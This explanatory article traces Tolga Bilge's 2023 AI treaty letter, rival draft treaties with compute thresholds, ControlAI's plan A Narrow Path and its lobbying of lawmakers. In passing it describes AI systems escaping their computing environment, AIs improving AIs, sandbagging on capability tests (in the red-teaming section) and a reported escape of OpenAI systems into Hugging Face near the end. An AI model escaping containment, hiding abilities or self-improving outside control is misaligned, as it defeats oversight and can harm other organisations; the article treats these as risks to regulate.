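# After the 2023 AI treaty letter: Tolga Bilge, ControlAI and A Narrow Path

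## The 2023 treaty letter and the draft treaties around it

The AI treaty letter is an open letter of October 2023 that asks governments to negotiate and ratify an international treaty on the safety of artificial intelligence. Tolga Bilge, a British forecaster and mathematics student, led the effort. His group announced the letter on 30 October, two days before the United Kingdom opened the first global summit on AI safety. Bilge was also the lead author of a companion draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), which added specific figures to the letter's requests. He later became a policy researcher at the campaign group ControlAI, and in 2024 he co-wrote its plan *A Narrow Path* with Andrea Miotti, Dave Kasten and James Newport. Miotti had been drafting his own proposals in the same weeks of 2023 as Bilge.

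Bilge came to the subject from forecasting. The group's announcement, PR Newswire's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), describes him as a master's student at the University of Bergen and a "superforecaster", a title the firm Good Judgment gives to people with unusually accurate records of forecasting world events. He belonged to Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, and also forecast for the Swift Centre. Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, a page of members' track records, lists his Brier score on a public forecasting site as 0.164, against a median of 0.254. A Brier score is the average of the squared differences between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better.

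Three of his four named colleagues on the letter also came from Samotsvety: Eli Lifland, who co-founded it; Jonathan Mann, a cybersecurity architect; and Molly Hickman, a data scientist at the Forecasting Research Institute. The fourth, Siméon Campos, had co-founded SaferAI, a risk-management organisation working on European technical standards for AI. A good forecasting record is a reason to take someone's probabilities seriously, but it is weak evidence of skill at drafting treaties.

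The letter has four main requests. Governments would set global limits on the computation that anyone may use to train a single AI model, with a procedure for lowering those limits as training methods improve. They would found a "CERN for AI safety", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many states fund together, where countries would pool money and expertise for safety research and develop safe AI jointly. They would open up access to safe models through APIs, which let outside software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers, so that countries would have less reason to race to build their own. A commission would monitor compliance with the treaty, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. As a first step, the group wanted the summit to set up a working group to draft a blueprint.

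The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Yi Zeng, a Chinese specialist in AI governance; and Luke Muehlhauser, a board member of the AI company Anthropic. Signing the letter did not mean endorsing TAISC's figures. Bengio, for example, asked in a statement he added that companies building beyond some level of computation be "demonstrably safe", a much milder demand than taking such work away from companies altogether.

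### Training compute as a first filter

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of word fragments in the training text, then by six. A model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion fragments of training text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding one to the exponent means ten times as many operations, so 10^25 is a hundred times 10^23.

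A compute threshold is a point on this scale. Depending on the proposal, a developer needs permission to build a model above it, must leave the work to a designated laboratory, or is forbidden to build the model at all.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, explains why a threshold might be based on training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models can pose more risk. Both relationships are only tendencies, and scaling laws are observed patterns that may not continue to hold. Specialists also disagree about what to count. Some would include only the main training run, while others would add the computation used for later improvements or for running the finished model. The review therefore treats training compute as an "initial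 filter", a phrase it takes from the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, to identify models that need closer examination through evaluations and audits.

The alternatives have worse problems. Dangerous capabilities are hard to predict before training, and there is no standard measure of training data quality. The number of parameters rises with training compute but is harder to monitor. Compute depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, so authorities can count it and withhold it.

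Governments were also turning to compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models above 10^26. The treaty drafts of that autumn set lower thresholds, with much heavier consequences for crossing them.

### TAISC and its joint laboratory

According to Scholefield and colleagues, who thank Bilge for his insights, TAISC has two compute thresholds. Only a new Joint AI Safety Laboratory (JAISL) could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody, including JAISL, could develop models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

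That gives three tiers. Below 10^23 FLOP, companies and universities would face no compute limit. Between 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, JAISL would have a monopoly. It would develop advanced models and study how to make them safe, including how to get an AI system to pursue what people intend ("the alignment problem"). Anything above that range would be prohibited unconditionally. JAISL is the counterpart of the letter's "CERN", and an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission is the counterpart of its compliance commission.

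These thresholds are strict. The 10-billion-parameter model in the example above is small by the standards of the leading companies, but it would exceed the lower threshold. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the level at which European law adds duties, would use a hundred times as much compute as that threshold.

TAISC also uses compute as more than a filter. The number of operations alone decides whether a company may proceed, and no test result can change that. A defender of the draft could answer that tests are not good enough to decide such things. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK's own AI safety institute has conceded that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. This is a fair answer, but it makes the draft depend heavily on its exact figures, and no scaling law identifies the amount of compute at which danger begins.

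### MAGIC and the compute-cap treaty

Miotti started by proposing the laboratory. In mid-October 2023, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international facility that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

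Hausenloy and colleagues argued that testing a model after it was built, which many proposals at the time relied on, was too late because a system might become dangerous during training. They pointed out that governments do not wait for a new biological weapon to exist before they control it. Under their plan, member states would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above a set size. The companies already track the size of the jobs they host for billing and to enforce their terms of service. Over the longer run, members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and restrict chip exports to states that stayed outside or broke the rules.

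Inside MAGIC, researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time, and rework them until people could understand how they worked and what their limits were. They would make the next model somewhat more capable only after proving the current one safe. If the proof failed, they would stop and wait for new ideas. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results from narrow systems.

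The three concede that safer designs may be slower and less useful, a drawback they call a "safety tax", and that one central institution may find fewer good ideas than many competing groups would. They also concede that a method for getting more out of small, constrained models could do harm if it leaked, since others could apply it to the largest ones. They leave aside whether any government would agree to the scheme.

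The MAGIC proposal doesn't give a figure for the cap. In *Taking control*, a set of recommendations for the UK summit, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed 10^24 FLOP, which they described as "around the size of ChatGPT". Only MAGIC would be allowed to exceed it. By then both men listed ControlAI as an affiliation, and Miotti was also at Conjecture, an AI safety company whose chief executive, Connor Leahy, had signed Bilge's letter.

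In November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) turned the idea into fourteen articles of treaty text. From 10^21 FLOP, the Danger Threshold, developers would have to show that they follow safety rules, such as outside audits, information security and risk estimates. From 10^24 FLOP, the Moratorium Threshold, states would prohibit both civilian and military AI systems. The prohibition would cover possession and use, so it would apply to existing models above the threshold as well as new ones. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across most or all tasks) at any level of compute. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, since algorithmic progress lets developers reach a given ability with less compute.

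### Where the two designs part

Both drafts base their rules on training compute, with a complete ban at the top of the scale and supervision by an international body. They differ in their rules for the middle of the scale.

| | TAISC | Miotti and Wasil treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^21 FLOP | No compute limit | No compute limit |
| 10^21 to 10^23 FLOP | No compute limit | Developers must follow safety rules |
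| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | JAISL only | Developers must follow safety rules |
| 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | JAISL only | Ban for everyone |
| Above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Ban for everyone | Ban for everyone |
| International body | A commission and JAISL | An agency, for states to negotiate later |

Neither draft is stricter at every level of compute. Miotti and Wasil's text would let a company train a model at 5 × 10^23 FLOP if it followed the rules, while TAISC would not. At 5 × 10^24 FLOP, both would bar the company from training the model, but TAISC would still let a joint laboratory build it.

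The deeper difference is in how that laboratory is treated, and even Miotti and Wasil's own two papers differ on this. *Taking control* exempts MAGIC from the cap, but the treaty text has no such exemption. The treaty's future agency would study "highly powerful" AI systems and could lift the moratorium if there were "compelling evidence" that the agency can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. It is unclear how the agency would gather that evidence without building anything above the cap.

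A serious argument against any exemption is that if a model is dangerous because nobody knows how to control it, it is also dangerous in an international laboratory, even one with better security. The argument for an exemption is that someone has to do the research, and a laboratory with no competitors can go slowly and stop. TAISC's upper line is a compromise that leaves room for research but sets a hard limit on it. Scholefield and colleagues, who reviewed these drafts among others, opposed an exemption for an international research institute. *A Narrow Path* also includes an international laboratory, called GUARD.

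People also disagreed about whether states would sign such a treaty. Bilge called safe AI "as much a geopolitical problem as a technical one" and wanted the United States and China to put their differences aside to achieve it. Geoffrey Odlum, a former American diplomat who had worked on nuclear non-proliferation treaties, thought the plan was achievable and that only political will was missing, PR Newswire reported. Other researchers in Scholefield and colleagues' review expect great-power rivalry, differing approaches to regulation and slow ratification to prevent a treaty for some time, and they would rather build on voluntary standards and existing institutions. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would take effect after only two ratifications, so two small countries could bring it into force without binding any leading AI developer.

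In 2023, Miotti and Wasil wrote in their introduction that their treaty incorporates some principles from TAISC, along with others from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. So Miotti knew Bilge's draft and drew on it about a year before the two published a plan together. It is harder to tell which principles he took, because the most obvious shared features, a limit on training compute and an international body, were already in the MAGIC proposal of mid-October. The similarity between JAISL and MAGIC is weaker evidence of borrowing in either direction, because the idea of a CERN for AI was older than both. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, had been calling for one since 2017.

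## A Narrow Path, the plan of October 2024

On 7 October 2024, just under a year after the treaty letter, Miotti, Kasten and Bilge (2024) announced *A Narrow Path* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Newport, the plan's fourth author, is not named on the post. The post does not show who wrote which part, so there is no basis for crediting any single idea in the plan to Bilge alone.

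*A Narrow Path* assumes that AI poses a risk of extinction. It seeks a response that would solve the problem "for at least 20 years" and lead to a stable world, with states acting together and no single state imposing the outcome. These conditions rule out one country racing ahead and using its lead to stop everyone else, because that would be an imposed outcome. They also rule out a voluntary pause among companies, because it is unlikely to last two decades.

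*A Narrow Path* says its authors had found no other plan that tried to address the issue comprehensively. Miotti and Bilge had each drafted a treaty in 2023, so this judgement included their own earlier work. Those drafts dealt mainly with promises between states. The new plan also covers what each government would do at home and how people would use the time gained.

A Narrow Path has three phases. Phase 0, "Safety", is a set of measures for countries to take immediately so that nobody can develop superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, "Stability", builds international institutions to keep those measures from collapsing. Phase 2, "Flourishing", is a scientific programme for building powerful AI that people can control. A Narrow Path qualifies its promises for the first two phases with the words "with correct execution", so the 20 years is a design target rather than a forecast.

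### The four safety conditions

Phase 0 has four safety conditions and six policies to enforce them. ControlAI later built a campaign, the Direct Institutional Plan, which applies the principles of *A Narrow Path*, according to Longterm Wiki's *Designing the DIP*, a copy of ControlAI's explanation. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI's short brief for the campaign, turns the conditions into four prohibitions and gives the figures for the licensing system used below.

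The brief prohibits superintelligence, which it describes as AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. A chess program that beats every human player would be legal because its skill is narrow.

A Narrow Path also prohibits "unbounded" AI, meaning any system without a safety case, which is a robust argument for why the system will not use the capabilities that people are worried about. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator could stop a system for lacking such an argument, without having to show that the system is dangerous.

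Under the ban on "environmental breakout", AI systems must not be able to escape the computing environment their developers assigned them. The regulator could also forbid a system from using outside networks, even with authorisation. This could affect many ordinary products, since AI agents do much of their useful work by browsing the web and operating other programs with the user's permission.

The last condition is "no AIs improving AIs". The worry is a feedback loop in which each AI system designs a better one, faster than any regulator can react. A Narrow Path limits the policy to "found systems", its term for AI found through mathematical optimisation, as opposed to AI or other code written by people.

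The four conditions cover different routes to the same disaster. A company might build superintelligence directly, or it might build something weaker that then improves itself or copies itself to computers the company doesn't control. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti discussed self-improving and unbounded systems and the difficulty of predicting what future AI will be able to do. If developers can't predict a model's abilities, they can't promise that it will stay below a limit on ability.

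That difficulty also affects the plan. The ban on superintelligence in Phase 0 needs a way to measure general intelligence, but *A Narrow Path* puts the "science and metrology of intelligence" (metrology is the science of measurement) in Phase 2. For the first 20 years, regulators would have to enforce a limit on something they couldn't measure well. This is probably why the licensing system still relies on compute.

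### Licences and their thresholds

Under the brief, each country would turn its AI safety institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, into an independent regulator. The regulator would issue three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | A detailed plan for reducing risks, with procedures for shutting the system down |
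| Compute | Cloud companies and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second | Hardware tracking and checks on who the customers are |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Changes must stay within the safety rules; approval is automatic if they add no significant capabilities |

The training threshold is measured in total operations, and the compute threshold in operations per second. A data centre running at exactly 10^17 operations per second would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to perform 10^25 operations. So in principle, anyone who wants to cross the training threshold in a reasonable time has to use a facility that the regulator already knows about.

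The speed threshold is low. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip when the plan came out, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format that developers often use for training. About a hundred of these chips would be enough to require a compute licence, so the rule would cover many universities and small companies as well as giant data centres.

The prohibitions would also apply below the thresholds. If a developer broke a prohibition, the regulator could revoke its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. The plan would also let regulators dissolve a company in extreme cases and auction its assets. An AI Safety Board, advised by a group of scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down.

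### A large training run under the plan

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days. This is five times the training threshold, so the company applies for a training licence before it starts. Its application explains how it will reduce the risks and under what conditions it will shut the system down, in line with the commitments that leading AI companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. The company also needs a safety case, and the project ends if it can't explain why the finished model won't use dangerous capabilities.

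The company then needs a data centre to train the model. Finishing in 90 days takes about 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second, 64 times the level at which a data centre needs a compute licence. The data centre's owner must therefore check the company's identity and track the hardware. The company's engineers can write the training program themselves, but they are not allowed to use an existing found system to improve the new model.

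Under the plan, the authorities can call on the data centre or the developer to shut a model down in an emergency during training. One reader commented that whoever carried out the shutdown might be slow to act because it would be expensive for them. The reader suggested letting the regulator shut models down itself, with companies able to sue for damages if it did so needlessly. The reader added that the plan may already intend to move control away from companies, since it also includes controls built into the chips, and shutdown by companies may only be a stopgap until those are widespread.

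Another company that wanted to build a product on the finished model would apply for an application licence. It would get the licence automatically if the product added no significant capabilities.

Under the 2023 drafts, the company could not have done this run. TAISC would have banned it even for its joint laboratory, because 5 × 10^25 FLOP is twice its upper limit, and Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have banned it too. Under ControlAI's licensing system, the company can go ahead if it satisfies the regulator.

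### The international phases

The plan's treaty system begins in Phase 0, alongside the national laws. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* later stated more explicitly that countries would first pass the measures at home, then build enough consensus and pressure for an international treaty.

Phase 1 is meant to make the arrangement last. A Narrow Path names two threats to it: rivalry between states, and secret or unauthorised AI development by states or other groups. To counter them, it proposes an international system of oversight and GUARD, a laboratory where member countries would do AI research jointly. Phase 1 also deals with states that break their commitments.

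One reader compared the idea to a Manhattan Project for AI, with more attention to long-term stability and a ban on competitors. The reader also suggested that GUARD could sell shares, and subscriptions to its models, to win over the industry and work faster. Selling access is somewhat like the 2023 letter's request to open up safe models. Selling shares is harder to reconcile with the plan, because investors wanting a return would pressure GUARD to hurry.

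In Phase 2, scientists would learn to measure intelligence properly and engineers would learn to build AI that is safe by design. Only then would people build "transformative AI", AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. A Narrow Path expresses the hope that this would end disease and extreme poverty and provide almost unlimited energy. The long pause is meant to give the science time to catch up, not to stop AI permanently.

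### What the plan added to the letter

The two institutions in Bilge's letter both have counterparts in A Narrow Path. The compliance commission corresponds to the international oversight system of Phase 1, and the "CERN for AI safety" corresponds to GUARD. GUARD also resembles MAGIC, the single laboratory that Miotti had proposed with Hausenloy and Dennis. People behind both earlier laboratory proposals helped write A Narrow Path, so some continuity is certain, but the resemblance alone doesn't show which proposal influenced GUARD more.

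The larger change is that A Narrow Path starts with national regulators. The letter relies mainly on governments negotiating with each other, and little happens until they agree. Under the plan, a country can pass a licensing law and ban dangerous kinds of AI without waiting for others. Campaigners can therefore press a single parliament to act, but the first countries to do so bear the burden of regulation while their rivals carry on.

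ControlAI's brief also uses compute differently from TAISC, which used the number of operations to determine who could build a model and whether anyone could. The brief uses compute to determine who needs a licence, but bases its absolute bans on what a system can do. Its training threshold is a hundred times higher than the point at which TAISC would have excluded companies, and ten times higher than the threshold in Miotti and Wasil's moratorium. It matches the level at which European law already adds duties, which probably makes it easier to propose to lawmakers. But the bans now require judging a system's capabilities, which is much harder than counting operations.

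### Found systems and ordinary AI

The condition against AIs improving AIs drew criticism as soon as the plan came out. One reader argued that it guarded against few dangers that the other three conditions didn't cover, and thought governments would find it too unpopular to adopt or would weaken it until it was useless. The authors asked whether the reader still found it too onerous after seeing the policy in Phase 0. They wrote that their definition of found systems limited the rule to "a very small subset of all AI activities" and left most harmless software alone.

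In a follow-up comment, someone asked whether the definition would cover nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. It would, because developers produce language models by mathematical optimisation, which makes them found systems. A language model runs on billions of numbers called weights, which nobody writes by hand. Developers start with random weights and use a method called gradient descent, which adjusts them slightly, over and over, to reduce the model's errors.

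The policy would still allow found systems to do tasks that don't improve another AI, so ChatGPT could draft letters or explain a tax form. It would mostly affect AI developers, who use existing models to write code for new ones and to grade their answers during training. The rule is therefore narrower than the follow-up question implies, but it covers a central part of the industry's work, which the phrase in A Narrow Path makes sound marginal.

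The boundary is also hard to draw. Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot to fix a bug in a training program. If that counts as an AI improving an AI, the regulator has to monitor everyday conversations. If it doesn't, a company can break up a large research project into thousands of such requests. The original objection, that the rule would be either too unpopular or too weak, remains fairly strong despite the reply to it.

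### Algorithmic progress outside the data centre

Another reader, who had written a rival plan, thought the main weakness of A Narrow Path was its reliance on large data centres. Regulators can watch the data centres where companies do their biggest training runs, but they can't easily stop people from discovering better training methods. A researcher can develop many such methods on modest equipment and publish them for everyone to use.

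The plan's ban on AIs improving AIs would slow progress from automated research. The AI Safety Board could lower the thresholds, and the prohibitions on dangerous capabilities would also apply to small models. However, a regulator is unlikely to notice a breach where it doesn't inspect, and human researchers would still be free to work on better methods.

The two thresholds would offer less protection as training methods improved. A facility just under the speed limit needs more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. If better methods produced an equally capable model with 10^24, the same facility could train it in 116 days without a licence. After another tenfold improvement, it would take less than two weeks. To keep up, the board would have to lower both thresholds, and each reduction would bring more small organisations into the licensing system. That may be tolerable for a few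 years, but it is a serious problem for a plan meant to last 20 years.

### The evidence in the introduction

One commenter checked the factual claims in the plan's introduction against their footnotes and found about half of them well supported. The source for the claim that people can already create AI to "rival humanity" was a March 2023 magazine article in which a writer gave ChatGPT an IQ test. The commenter thought the claim was probably true but the article was poor evidence for it. Another claim, that superintelligence might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, had no source.

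The commenter accepted two other claims. The first was that world leaders and prominent scientists had acknowledged the risk of catastrophe, which the footnotes mostly supported. The second was that AI companies treat superintelligence as a matter of "when", not "if". Someone else disputed the commenter's acceptance of the second claim. One of its two sources was an essay an Anthropic employee had written in a personal capacity, and both used cautious wording such as "could arrive".

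These criticisms of the writing are fair, though the commenter added that such lapses are fairly normal in advocacy. They do limited damage to the plan, which is explicitly about what to do *if* the risk is real. The cost estimate matters most. If superintelligence costs hundreds of billions of dollars, only a few states and companies can attempt it, and regulators can watch them all. A much lower cost would let more builders try and make the plan harder to enforce.

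### The risk inside an exempt laboratory

Once GUARD's competitors are banned, the laboratory may do work that is prohibited for everyone else. One critic of the 2023 drafts had already objected to this kind of exemption. The critic argued that if the compute threshold is low enough that crossing it is certainly safe, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects, and if it is high enough that crossing it might be dangerous, it is dangerous for an international laboratory too.

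The plan's order of work is a partial answer, because transformative AI comes in Phase 2, after researchers have laid the scientific foundations. The MAGIC proposal had similarly required proof that each model was safe before work began on the next. A laboratory that kept to this order would take fewer risks than companies racing each other, and it could also do much useful research on existing models.

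That answer depends on the laboratory's scientists recognising when their evidence isn't good enough, and on its member governments accepting years without a result. The case for GUARD is therefore strongest if its own models stay below a firm upper limit, as TAISC required of JAISL. An exemption without such a limit would let the institution with the most interest in continuing decide whether to take an extinction risk.

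### The red-teaming exercise of 2025

In June 2025 ControlAI held a policy sprint with Apart Research, an organisation that runs short research competitions on AI safety. Outside participants "red-teamed" the plan, examining it as an opponent would for loopholes and ways it could fail.

Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* records a project in which Gideon Daniel Giftson T reviewed all six policies of Phase 0. He found vague definitions and judged the policies on AI capabilities technically unsound. He also thought that the licensing system was inequitable, that the plan made no provision for rare and extreme events, and that states needed better incentives to join the treaty. He proposed extending oversight to chip manufacturing and placing a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. He concluded that even with his changes, the plan could not guarantee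 20 years without superintelligence.

A reviewer called the analysis thoughtful and highlighted its points about the lack of incentives to join the treaty system in Phase 0 and about sandbagging, in which an AI system performs worse on a test than it could, whether by its own doing or its developer's. This is a particular problem for rules based on capability, because a model with hidden abilities can appear to comply.

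Another participant considered how the plan would work in China. A Narrow Path calls for national regulators to have "adequate independence from political decision-making", which is hard to imagine in a one-party state. Local governments might also protect AI companies that bring them growth and prestige. Something similar happened during China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, when local authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors.

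The participant recommended dropping the demand for independence and concentrating on competence and verification. China's civil nuclear industry already works this way, with regulators inside party-led ministries and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The participant was also concerned about timing. The plan deals with defecting states in Phase 1, but a country's reasons to defect could grow much earlier, for example as it learns to make its own advanced chips and has less to lose from sanctions. The participant therefore wanted to reward membership from the beginning, such as with access to chips and senior roles in GUARD. Bilge and Kasten, who co-wrote the plan, gave feedback on this work.

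## ControlAI's campaign among lawmakers and Bilge's part in it

In December 2024, two months after the announcement of *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI began contacting British lawmakers it had never met to brief them on the risk of human extinction from AI. Less than two years later, it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries, and a Labour MP had introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to ban superintelligence. Bilge worked at ControlAI during this period, but his documented contribution is research and writing. ControlAI's accounts of its briefings credit the team as a whole or name other people.

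### Bilge's research and writing

On his Bluesky page, Bilge (2025) described himself as an AI policy researcher at ControlAI and still listed the websites of both the 2023 letter and TAISC. In June 2026, the newsletter directory Reletter listed him with the same job title as a writer of ControlAI's newsletter. The newsletter includes a weekly round-up of AI news. A November 2024 issue covered both an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should not control nuclear weapons and a US commission's call for a race to AGI. Several people write the newsletter, so it is better evidence of ControlAI's positions than of Bilge's own.

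His views are clearer in two essays he published under his own name. *Two Years of AI Politics*, from the end of December 2024, reviews the main events in AI policy and considers what needs to change. In the subtitle, Bilge wrote that the situation had worsened despite early success and would probably worsen further. The two years included his own treaty letter, so he was also judging a movement he belonged to.

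In *Stargate-gate* (February 2025), Bilge asked whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had lied to President Trump about Stargate. Reletter's *Tolga Bilge* describes Stargate as a $500 billion project to expand AI infrastructure in the United States. Elon Musk had said the companies didn't have the money, and Microsoft's chief executive had said that his company's $80 billion was for its own cloud service. Bilge also pointed to reporting that the backers might have only $52 billion. This evidence supports his doubts about the funding but doesn't establish a lie, since companies often announce projects before they have raised all the money.

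ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees*, a list first published in January 2025, shows the same distrust of company statements. It pairs statements by AI companies and their leaders with conduct that ControlAI considers inconsistent with them. The best entries concern specific commitments. Anthropic, for example, had said it would not work to advance the state of the art, but later released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it said "raises the industry bar for intelligence".

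Other entries are weaker. Altman once warned that if AI development went wrong, it could mean "lights out for all of us", and later said that AGI would change the world "much less than we think". He may have adopted a more convenient tone or changed his mind, but he didn't break a promise. ControlAI also accuses Anthropic of lobbying against testing rules in California. Anthropic pressed for changes to the state's 2024 safety bill, but then wrote that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

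Bilge shared the list and its February 2025 sequel on his page. ControlAI presents both as its own work, so it is unclear which entries he researched. In January 2025 he also shared a ControlAI thread calling for a treaty to set common "redlines" on AI. The list supports the case for a treaty, because if companies don't keep voluntary commitments, governments have a reason to impose binding ones.

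### How ControlAI recruits lawmakers

Under ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, staff email a lawmaker, hold a briefing online or in person, and ask the lawmaker to sign a public statement. They then help supportive lawmakers speak out and use parliamentary procedure, for example by asking for a debate or proposing an amendment.

That March, Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), argued that an international ban would take money, diplomatic effort and sustained attention, which governments won't commit unless their leaders believe the danger is real. ControlAI therefore tries to spread awareness first. It hopes that a group of convinced countries will then negotiate agreements modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, enforced by inspections and sanctions.

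ControlAI also provides online tools for writing to representatives. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people had used them to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. Few of the British signatures came from these messages. A study co-written by lgonza, a member of Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, estimates that about 10,000 emails from British subscribers produced five to ten supporters.

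Briefings worked much better. About three staff members held more than 160 meetings with British politicians, and 48.5% of the politicians they met who weren't already supporters went on to support the cause. Politicians who accept a meeting with an unknown group about human extinction are probably more open to its message than those who ignore the email, so that rate might not hold if ControlAI could meet everyone in Parliament.

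Nearly all the figures below come from ControlAI, through its posts (2025), Miotti's post, data it gave to lgonza, and its homepage, *Superintelligent AI*. The December figure comes from Labour MP Alex Sobel's LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

| Date | Supporters of the statements | Briefings |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 85 in the UK, then 90 within a week | |
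| December 2025 | Over 100 in the UK | |
| January 2026 | Over 110 in the UK | Over 200 parliamentarians |
| March 2026 | | 279 lawmakers and over 90 US congressional offices |
| May 2026 | 125 in the UK | |
| August 2026 | Over 125 in the UK, over 30 in Canada | Over 400 lawmakers in the US, UK, Canada and Germany |

Recruitment in Britain slowed in 2026, and most of the growth in briefings came from other countries. In Canada and Germany, where ControlAI had one staff member per country, the combined number of lawmakers briefed rose from about 50 to over 100 in the first two months of the year.

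### From binding rules to a ban

In January 2025 ControlAI launched an open call for "binding rules on dangerous AI development". In early February it announced that politicians from across the British parties supported the call. By September, its new campaign called for a ban on developing superintelligence. *A Narrow Path* had already included such a ban, so ControlAI's position hadn't changed. It had started with a request that more politicians could accept.

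The statement that British lawmakers signed, which lgonza and a co-author reproduce, cites warnings about extinction from scientists and company leaders, and says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but doesn't call for a ban or mention a treaty. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy. Some signatories have relevant experience. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Britain lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, near the top.

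Sobel went further than the statement. In his article for LabourList, he called for a bill that would make it illegal to pursue superintelligence and make the government's AI Security Institute the regulator, much as ControlAI's policy brief had proposed. The bill would not restrict specialised AI.

Parliament discussed the subject several times that winter, but ControlAI wasn't the only group behind the discussions. An MP who spoke in a Commons debate on AI safety on 10 December thanked two people from PauseAI, another campaign group, for help preparing for it, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). PauseAI had also sent MPs a briefing.

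ControlAI takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. In the first, on 26 January, a peer quoted warnings about loss of control from the head of MI5 and the AI Security Institute, and urged the government to start talking to other countries (Westminster Brief). In the second, on 29 January, a peer on the government's side said they were "no Luddite" but that ministers couldn't ignore the huge risks of superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI had briefed many peers by then and may well have prompted the debates, but the peer who quoted those warnings had reasons for concern besides any briefing from ControlAI.

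There is better evidence of its influence on an amendment that Sobel drafted with ControlAI's input and proposed with other MPs on 18 March 2026. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The amendment would have added a "kill switch" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, letting a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency likely to cause widespread failure of critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have had to report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that the amendment's definition of superintelligence could be the first in law anywhere.

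The amendment wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence, and a shutdown works only if officials notice the danger in time and the system is running on British computers. Sobel accepted that the power had limits. In a July 2026 article for PoliticsHome, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he asked what a country could do about systems more capable than its own safety engineers. OpenAI's systems had just escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, and he called this an early warning. He urged the House of Lords to take up the kill switch in the autumn and announced a separate bill for a ban.

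### Canada and the United States

The Canadian campaign asked for a ban from the start. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada, as it stood in early June 2026, calls on the country to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. The phrase comes from Cold War arms control and means the parties would check on one another instead of relying on promises. Canadian signatories have therefore endorsed something much closer to Bilge's 2023 letter than British signatories have.

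The supporters in June included Conservatives, senators and two former cabinet ministers, Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson. One MP, Martin Champoux, signed for all Bloc Québécois MPs. The list had 13 names, while ControlAI claimed more than 30 Canadian supporters by August. Much of the difference may come from counting each of the Bloc's more than twenty MPs.

Canada's Parliament also held a series of hearings on AI risk, which Miotti attributes to ControlAI's work. He testified, as did Connor Leahy and speakers from other organisations, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Hearings are a more concrete result than briefings because they put the argument on the public record and let lawmakers question it.

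ControlAI started work in the United States in mid-2025 and had briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff by June 2026. Most were staff. By lgonza's count, it had briefed 18 members and the staff of more than 90 offices as of May. Leahy, a signatory of the 2023 letter, now leads this work. ControlAI does not support a moratorium on AI data centres, arguing that a moratorium wouldn't deal with the risk of extinction.

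### Sobel's bill and the government's reply

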